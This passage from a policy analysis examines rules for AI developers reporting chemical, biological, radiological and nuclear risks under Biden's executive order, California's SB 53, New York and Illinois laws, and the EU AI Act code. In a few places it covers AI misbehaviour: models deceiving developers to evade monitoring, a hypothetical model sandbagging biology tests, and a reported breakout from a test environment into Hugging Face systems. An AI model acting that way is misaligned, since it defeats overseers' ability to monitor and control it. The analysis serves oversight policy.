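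This list was narrower than the definition. It did not name chemical, radiological or nuclear tests, and its wording excluded tests of how much a model would help a state weapons programme. It also covered only tests that a company had chosen to run. A developer that never tested for biological uplift would have had no biological results to report, which creates the incentive against testing that Kolt and colleagues warned about.

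### Using a law about industrial supply

Congress had not passed a law requiring these reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute of 1950. Its best-known powers let a president put defence contracts ahead of other orders (Title I) and subsidise the production of essential goods (Title III). Section 705, in Title VII, lets the government demand reports and records needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

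The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs such studies, explained its use of the Act in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The bureau argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government must therefore know who is building these models, whether they are reliable and whether an enemy could tamper with them. The bureau raised biological weapons only in the last step of its argument. It said adversaries or terrorists might use the same models to develop weapons, so the government needs to know about dangerous capabilities to decide whether defence industries need investment to counteract them.

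Critics replied that the Act is about producing things. The Washington Times (2024) reported that members of the House Oversight Committee disagreed in March 2024 over whether Biden had gone too far. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argues that the Act's text is about making critical materials available for defence. Mehra adds that presidents have mostly used it for tangible shortages, from strategic minerals in the 1950s to ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. On this view, collecting information about a speculative future threat has too little connection to supply. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, call Title VII a "potpourri" of provisions meant to help administer the Act, and a poor basis for governing frontier models. They were writing about a proposal to make companies submit their models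 for government vetting, which demands more than reporting test results.

The main reply is that section 705 is broadly worded and that a demand for information neither restricts production nor takes anything away from a company. The Act's definition of "national defense" also includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from July 2024, calls two common objections "legally dubious": that the Act covers production and not restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. But the memorandum also expresses unease about how Biden had used the power, because a duty to keep reporting indefinitely in peacetime was unusual. The bureau's surveys had traditionally captured an industry at one moment, and its last survey of AI dated from 1994.

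The government's case looks strong for a single survey but weaker for a permanent system. Mehra's account of the order's aims relies on the order's opening sections, which discuss fraud, discrimination and the labelling of AI content, while section 4.2 itself refers to national defence and critical infrastructure. However, the information has to serve the purposes of the Act, and a finding that a chatbot helps novices with biology has little to do with supply problems. Nobody had filed a lawsuit by the July 2024 memorandum.

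Biden's order still matters as a precedent. In February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and Defense Secretary Hegseth, a Lawfare article observed that the order makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. That does not make every demand lawful, and the article distinguished Biden's request for information from the Title I power to compel that Hegseth was probably threatening to use.

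### From a survey to a quarterly schedule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning covered models. Three days later, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the administration was about to put the requirement into effect. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Section 4.2 could give officials information relevant to that question, but no power to delay a release if the results concerned them. Companies had agreed on categories of tests but had no common standard for carrying them out, so officials would have faced the incompatible baselines described earlier.

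The rule proposed in September 2024 would have turned the survey into a regular process. It would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States. Each quarter they would email the bureau about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. The bureau would then send questions about training, security and red-team results. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a complete one. After reporting a covered activity, a company would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to declare, if that was the case.

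The schedule was better suited to monitoring the industry than to warning of a dangerous model, because no provision required a company to report a worrying test result early. Suppose a company told the bureau on 15 July that it was training a model, and answered the bureau's questions by late August. In September its testers found that the model gave novices substantial help with biological weapons, and the company released it on 1 October. The next notification was due on 15 October. Unless the bureau asked again or the company volunteered the result, officials might not have received it until after the model's release.

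The quarterly schedule did not cover models trained mainly on biological sequences. The bureau said it would survey them separately, so the detailed process left out the models for which the order had set its strictest threshold.

Few companies would have had to report at first, since the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It also said the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", so the duty applied mostly to the next generation of models. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose tests of future large models.

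According to the Federal Register notice, companies completed the January survey and the bureau "collected information" through it. The notice does not name the companies or say how many answered, what they reported about biological weapons, or whether any official made a decision because of their answers. The Act partly explains these omissions, since it forbids publishing confidential survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. The notice also does not show whether the reports were candid or whether anyone with biological expertise read them.

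### The Homeland Security report on CBRN threats

The order also asked the Department of Homeland Security to assess how people might misuse AI to create CBRN threats, and to recommend ways to oversee the models. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished its 24-page report in late April 2024 and published it on 21 June, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology.

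The assignment covered all four hazards, but the report concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, gave three reasons in an interview with Nover, *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*: AI-assisted work in chemistry and biology was further advanced, some models already contained relevant information, and the Department of Energy was writing a separate classified report on radiological and nuclear threats. She said the study had left her more optimistic, partly because making a weapon remained physically hard.

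The office recommended adding AI-related CBRN risks to the intelligence and threat reports that federal agencies regularly share with one another and with state, local, tribal and territorial governments. This would help with a gap in section 4.2. Test results were to go to Commerce, but the people who respond to a chemical release or an outbreak work mainly in health departments and emergency services. Neither section 4.2 nor the proposed rule specified how, or how quickly, a worrying result would reach them.

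The office also wanted a standard framework under which outsiders would test models before release and developers would report potential hazards afterwards. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* adds that the office proposed common rules among agencies for classifying information about AI and CBRN threats, and training for testers who passed background checks or held security clearances. These proposals responded to the report's finding that developers had "inconsistent access" to experts on chemical and biological threats. Callahan said the companies wanted to do the job well but were "not quite sure exactly how".

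Another recommendation was a "safe harbor" from civil or criminal liability for people who report a danger. Callahan said it might protect someone who had accidentally created a new threat or someone who had noticed a suspicious development elsewhere. She added that this protection might require new regulation. The proposal could have brought in reports from laboratory staff and suppliers, whom the Commerce survey did not reach.

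The recommendations were not binding. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported that the office planned to explore how to carry them out through existing federal coordination groups and to include AI in its own threat assessments. Callahan was not asking for new powers at that stage.

### Revocation

Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order had lasted less than 15 months, and Commerce had not finalized its proposed rule, for which public comments had closed only the previous October. A final rule would have been somewhat harder to remove, because an agency normally must repeat notice and comment to repeal one.

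The order's central choice, to require the test results themselves, was a good one. That requirement would have covered the uncertain findings on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, provided that those models exceeded the computing threshold. Officials could then have drawn their own conclusions, at least about biology.

The system relied on presidential authority, so it was quick to create and easy to end. Commerce was sending out a compulsory survey within three months of Biden signing the order, far sooner than Congress could be expected to pass a law on a new technology. But a company deciding in 2024 whether to build a reporting team had to consider that the duty might end after the next election. A new president could revive the approach with another order only while Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force, and the extension in effect in early 2026 ran only through September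 2026. Trump's order of June 2026 relies on voluntary access to models, while bills in Congress would create a federal duty that a president could not revoke alone.

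## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

After Trump revoked Biden's order, states created the next binding duties to report, starting with California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. SB 53 covers all four CBRN hazards, but most of the incidents it makes reportable involve harm that has already happened. The law's other channels determine whether the state would learn of a dangerous capability before it causes harm.

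Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut their models down. Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed at only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold.

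The California law's demands are lighter, though. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, still complained that companies would be preparing for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms".

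### Who must report, and about which dangers

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biden's order used the same threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

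Nearly all the duties that matter for CBRN risk apply only to large developers. A smaller developer must report incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but it has to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one faces no such penalty for failing to report an incident.

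A developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A well-funded start-up with no product could train a model as capable as any on the market without having to report its biological tests to the state. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from the original $100 million in response to the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September.

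SB 53 does not cover specialised biological models, for which Biden's order had a separate threshold, because it applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* leaves open whether the department can persuade legislators.

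Most of the duties refer to "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
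- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Amazon's experiment showed that a model can provide "expert-level assistance" without much uplift, meaning that its help is good but makes little difference. A developer that looked only at uplift could therefore overlook assistance that meets this part of SB 53's definition.

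SB 53's definition leaves out risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion works like the baseline in an uplift study. A developer can argue that its model only repeated a textbook, but not that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer, so the baseline doesn't rise each time a rival releases a model.

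The exclusion also covers only information. A model that works out why one person's experiment failed may give advice that no website contains, even if every fact behind it is public. The committee's analysis similarly contrasts a search engine, which directs people to material, with a model that can combine the material and guide them through using it. A developer could still dispute whether a particular response is information or assistance.

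### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

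In California, deception by a model is the only type of reportable incident that can count without any harm. If an intruder copies the weights of a model that can help people make weapons, the state does not require an incident report until someone dies or is injured. Earlier versions of the bill were broader, and the committee's list of late changes includes narrowing some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

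This narrowing fits badly with the California Legislature's findings, which justify incident reports as a way to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge in frontier artificial intelligence models". Developers usually discover such capabilities through testing, which can happen months before anyone is hurt.

A developer must report an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. That authority need not be Cal OES. According to the committee's analysis, law enforcement can respond faster, and the developer would still have to report to Cal OES within the 15 days.

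SB 53 does not define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, points out. This matters especially in biology, where doctors might treat patients for weeks before anyone connected the illness with a chatbot. The developer's staff might then find a suspicious conversation, and later confirm that the user had followed the model's advice. The law does not specify which of these events starts the reporting period.

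It is also unclear whether the 24-hour rule covers a weapon that nobody has used. The committee cites a developer detecting that its model "helped develop a bioweapon" as a case for immediate notice. But the rule applies only to a critical safety incident, and an unused weapon has not yet caused the harm that the definition normally requires. A court could still adopt the committee's reading, since SB 53 requires that it be construed liberally in line with its purposes. A developer in this position should call the police without waiting for a lawyer to settle the question.

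### A biological finding with no harm yet

Suppose a large developer's testers find that a new model gives beginners substantial help with biological weapons. Staff already use the model, but the developer has not released it to the public and nobody has misused it. The finding may well show a catastrophic risk. Because that risk has not materialised, the finding is not a critical safety incident, and the developer has no duty to send an incident report.

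The developer might still have to report deception if the model had hidden its ability by deliberately doing badly on the biology tests. The law exempts deception during tests designed to provoke it, but that exemption would probably not apply here because these tests are designed to measure biological knowledge. The developer would then be reporting the model's behaviour, and the biological finding would be evidence of why that behaviour was dangerous.

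The finding would not appear in the published safety framework either. Every large developer must publish this document, which SB 53 calls a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

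SB 53 allows California to penalise a company that does not follow its own framework, which is an advance on the voluntary promises that METR compared in 2025. But the company still chooses the thresholds, and its framework describes how it will judge biological results without disclosing them.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can publish all of this in a system card.

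SB 53 handles uncertainty well in this respect, because the duty applies whether or not the company concludes that the model has crossed a threshold. It would therefore cover findings like those on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, where the developers could not rule out a dangerous capability.

However, officials get the same version of the transparency report as the public, at the same time, which can be as late as release day. A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect public safety, national security or its trade secrets. It must describe what kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to the state. A responsible company is likely to withhold from the public the details that a state health department would most need.

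If the company never releases the model, it does not have to publish a transparency report. Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A developer could therefore arrange months of expert biological testing, use the model internally throughout and publish nothing about the results.

SB 53 has one regular private reporting channel, designed for this period before release. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer gives Cal OES written notice of another reasonable schedule.

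Such a summary might not include the biological finding, depending on how the developer interprets "internal use". The testers asked what members of the public could do with the model after release, and on a narrow reading that risk does not result from internal use. A broader reading would cover the finding, because an employee with access to a version without safeguards could misuse the same ability. The only example of internal risk in SB 53 is a model that gets around oversight, so a developer could focus on that and leave biology out.

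The broader reading is more sensible, and some published guidance supports it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, recommends that companies report indicators of insider threats, mainly in confidence to regulators. It also recommends a new risk report whenever a company begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. SB 53 does not require such a report on the first day of internal use.

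A model could go from first internal use to release between one quarterly summary and the next. Maheshwari and colleagues note that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The quarterly rule proposed under Biden's order had a similar timing problem, but the order required companies to give the government their test results whether or not the danger came from internal use.

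### What Cal OES does with the reports

Cal OES took some months to build its reporting system, and in February 2026 companies still had to use contact details on its website. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page now links to a secure portal where developers can file incident reports and internal-use summaries, and where members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

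An incident report under SB 53 must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. This is enough to open a file, but judging a biological danger would also require knowing what the model can do, how the user got past its safeguards and whether other users have done the same. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but the law does not require them to.

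All the filings are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES must also restrict the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know.

Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They may share whistleblowers' reports on the same terms.

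The sharing provision does not mention internal-use summaries, although these are the filings most likely to contain a biological finding before release. Cal OES might find other legal authority to share them, or might decide that a state epidemiologist has a need to know. But an official who has just read an alarming summary should not have to work out whether the law allows them to call the health department. The Legislature could fix this by adding the summaries to the provision.

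Kolt and colleagues argued that a recipient needs technical competence and the authority to respond. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to employ anyone who can assess a CBRN claim. The office's authority under the law is mostly to read and forward what it receives. The law does not give it power to demand the full assessment behind a summary, test the model or delay its release.

The Reason Foundation worries that the quarterly summaries will become a formality. Companies must file them even when nothing has changed, and important information could get lost among routine reports unless Cal OES analyses what it receives and shares the results. This criticism is fair, but it is a stronger argument for making better use of the summaries than for requiring fewer. If companies also sent a short notice whenever a model's risk rating changed, the important reports would be easier to spot.

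From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report need not cover internal-use summaries. It may also contain little detail, because so few companies train models of this size that even a general description could identify one of them. Until the first report appears, there is no official count of filings, including on the portal page, by which to judge how developers are using the system.

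Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, and he can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the threat to its reputation probably matters more than the fine. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. He can also sue under other laws, so the suit alone doesn't show that California has enforced SB 53's reporting duties. A later section covers allegations that companies have breached SB 53.

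Cal OES can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least equivalent to California's. A developer that follows the designated federal standard then counts as complying with California's incident rules. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so the state could end up with consistent national rules but receive fewer reports itself. Congress could go further and override the state laws.

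*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published in November 2026, identifies three questions that California has yet to settle: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It argues that the state's early decisions on such questions will shape how it manages AI risk for years. In its account, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

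As written, SB 53 relies much more on trusting AI developers than on checking their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues partly concede this. They call the law a first step and say that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The group has first-hand knowledge of the subject, which is both a strength and a reason for some caution. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at Cal OES, and one of the study's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

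### Employees who know about a danger

The biological finding could also reach a government through SB 53's whistleblower rules, which protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. No one needs to have been hurt, so a biologist on the testing team who thought managers were hiding a serious result could report it months before release.

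The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. This list excludes Cal OES, the office that receives the company's own reports. The company may not punish the employee or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

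Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for employees to raise concerns. They must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates, and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. This may resolve a concern before it becomes a public dispute. It also creates a record that senior people knew about the problem, which would make it hard for them to claim ignorance later.

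Critics think the protection covers too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. One amendment removed contractors, so the new protections are for employees. This is a serious gap for CBRN testing because developers rely heavily on outside specialists, such as those at Deloitte and SecureBio, who may be the first to recognise a danger.

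SB 53's whistleblower protections can also exclude employees who aren't responsible for assessing risk, which may include an engineer who comes across a biological result by accident. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation of SB 53. It is less useful when the company has complied with the law but the model is dangerous anyway, as in the biological example.

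### What New York and Illinois do differently

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the law. The department has long experience of examining companies but less experience of emergencies than Cal OES. Neither agency is likely to employ specialists in biological weapons, so both will need to know which outside experts to consult.

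Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits, starting in 2028. California's bill had included audits starting in 2030, but the late amendments removed them. An auditor with enough access can compare a published summary with the tests behind it and notice if the company left out an unfavorable result. Yearly audits are too slow to warn of a new model's biological capabilities, but a company that expects an audit has a reason to report accurately in the meantime.

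AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to require reports before imposing fixed technical standards. It is also a reason to require reports early, since a company that reports only after an injury may have already replaced the model involved.

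### Outside verifiers and proposals to strengthen SB 53

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws that set rules for outside assessors without requiring any developer to hire one (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may audit AI for compliance with state law. SB 813 lets organisations apply for a higher, voluntary status as government-recognised verifiers.

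Auditors may not have financial or other interests that would impair their objectivity, and they may not review their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". For now a company may still assess itself, although an audit can help reduce its legal liability if its system causes harm.

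Auditors find it difficult to stay independent when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reports. The pressure is likely to be worse in CBRN testing, where few organisations have the necessary expertise and an assessor that loses one client could lose much of its access to frontier models.

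On 22 August 2026, OpenAI also urged California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request followed the July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the main proposals are closer monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

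OpenAI had fought SB 1047, so this looks like a reversal, but its position on SB 53 was less clear. Diario TI notes that in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked for state rules to fit with federal and international ones and did not mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI's new proposals respond to models acting on their own. They would do little to address the biological finding, which concerns what a person could do with a model that follows instructions.

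The expert group that Newsom convened in September released broader recommendations in November. They would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, expand the reporting of safety incidents, and protect contractors and former employees who blow the whistle. The group also suggested that officials themselves consider assigning auditors to companies, which would ease the pressure that Saurous described.

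The shorter deadline would help only after an event had qualified as an incident. For a biological finding, the proposal to require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment is more important. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could then learn of a dangerous capability before release, without waiting for an injury or for the developer to decide that the risk came from internal use.

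The recommendations, which are not binding, would also let California order a developer to halt a model that posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it. The state has no such power today. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

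## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Most leading AI developers have promised to send the European Union's AI Office a private and nearly complete account of a model's test results when they release it, whether or not the model has hurt anyone. California does not require this. The AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission, the EU's executive. The underlying duty comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the detail comes from a code of practice that companies can choose to sign. The AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine these developers only on 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of what it does with the reports.

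### Which models the Act covers

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risks arise from the abilities of the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread through the many products built on a model. Foreseeable harm to public health or security is enough for a risk to qualify, even if no attack has happened.

According to the law firm Steptoe, a model can enter this category in two ways. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in it, and the Commission can designate others, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. This compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. Small companies can report in less detail, but the Act has no revenue threshold like SB 53's.

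Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission that it has such a model. Article 55 then imposes four duties, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. Only the duty on incidents requires a developer to report to the regulator without being asked. Article 55 requires a developer to test for biological danger, but the commitment to send in the results before release appears only in the code.

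Specialised biological models probably fall outside these rules. According to Steptoe, the AI Office considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that designs proteins produces none of these outputs. Tech Policy Press finds this hard to reconcile with the Act, whose criteria for systemic risk explicitly include models that work with biological sequences. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the provider of this protein model should have to assess and reduce its potential for misuse. SB 53 has the same gap, but the Commission could close the EU's by revising its guidelines, without new legislation.

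### How the code turns the duty into steps

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* appeared in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should do to meet Article 55. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs who drafted the chapter, also co-wrote the 2024 reporting proposal by Kolt and colleagues, and the chapter adopts much of what that proposal recommended reporting to governments.

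Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The CBRN category covers attacks and accidents, including cases where a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could cause. Because increased harm counts, developers must also assess help to well-resourced experts, which Anthropic's CB-2 finding on Claude Mythos 5 did not cover. They must consider all four CBRN hazards (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), though many companies' own frameworks leave some out.

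For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It then compares the result with limits it has set in advance. The limits must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. The comparison must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has added safeguards or restricted the model, and then reassessed the risk.

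The estimate could supply the probability that was missing from the 2025 announcements, but the chapter allows a verbal rating such as "moderate", so a developer can comply without giving a number. As in California, the developer also chooses its own limits.

The chapter is more demanding about testing. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could, and they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as an acceptable method, which lets developers test for nuclear risk without assembling classified information.

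All of this goes into a safety framework, which the developer must approve at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval. The framework must state when the developer expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. A health ministry might find this forecast the most useful part, because stockpiling medicines or training laboratory staff takes longer than the time between a test result and a release. The forecast can be a wide range of dates, but it still gives more notice than any of the American rules.

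### What goes into a Model Report

The main document the AI Office receives is the Safety and Security Model Report, in which the developer must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. Without this requirement, an official would have to think to ask for both.

The report must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risks. The developer has to explain how it ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's abilities and how the scores compare with human scores, where a comparison exists. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Samples can contain information that scores leave out. For example, a biologist with five of Mythos 5's answers might have worked out, without Anthropic's help, why its virology score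 fell.

The developer must describe each safeguard, how well it withstands deliberate attack and where it falls short. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. This would make it harder to present a study of a safeguarded version, like OpenAI's novice study of ChatGPT agent, as evidence of what the underlying model can do. A separate part covers the security of the model's weights and the kinds of intruder the developer is trying to keep out.

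The code also requires developers to have independent outside testers evaluate the model for each systemic risk. It defines "independent" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The developer must include any available reports from these testers, as far as confidentiality allows, and describe the access and resources it gave them. The testers can instead give the AI Office that description themselves, which would let officials hear directly from a team that had too little time or only a restricted version of the model.

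A developer can skip outside testing if its model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it looked early and could not find a qualified tester. An open call lasting 20 business days would count as a search. The second exception could matter for CBRN, where few organisations have the expertise. A developer that relies on it must treat the lack of outside testing as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

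### When the report arrives, and who sees it

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer may deliver it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and receives an interim report straight away. The interim report must justify the release and describe any major changes in the overall risk, but it does not have to include the test results or the outside testers' reports.

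In the example from the section on Biden's order, a developer's testers found in September that a model gave novices substantial help with biological weapons, and the developer released the model on 1 October. If the developer had signed the code, the AI Office would have the full report on 1 October or, with the extension, by 22 October. Officials would receive the finding whether or not the developer believed that the model had crossed a threshold. Unless someone misused the model in its first three weeks, they would also receive it before any harm, which is much better than waiting for an injury. But the report might not arrive until the day of release or later, and the chapter does not require the developer to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing the model.

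A model that a company uses only internally would not need a Model Report, because the deadline depends on release. However, each report must describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ. This partly makes up for the gap, because officials should learn something about the company's next model.

Developers may not redact the version that goes to the AI Office, except where national security law requires it. This exception may rarely matter for biology, but it could remove the most important part of the reporting on nuclear weapons. American secrecy law may prevent a developer from sharing what the National Nuclear Security Administration found when it tested a model. The AI Office would know that someone had assessed the nuclear risk but not what they concluded.

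After release, the developer must update the report if it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds, for instance because of a near miss, a new tool or a better test. If the company changes the model itself, it must finish the update before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" to revise the report, then five business days to send it. If university researchers show a month after release that a model helps novices more than its developer thought, for example, the code sets no firm date for the updated report. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They are exempt if the model's abilities have not changed, a more capable replacement is less than a month away or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

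The public sees much less. A signatory publishes a summary of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. SB 53 guarantees the public more information but gives officials little beyond what the public can read. Europe's arrangement is better for CBRN risks because the most useful details are often too dangerous to publish.

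### Serious incidents

The code has a separate process for harm that has already happened. Under Article 55, developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Samwald and colleagues set outer limits that depend on what the model directly or indirectly led to:

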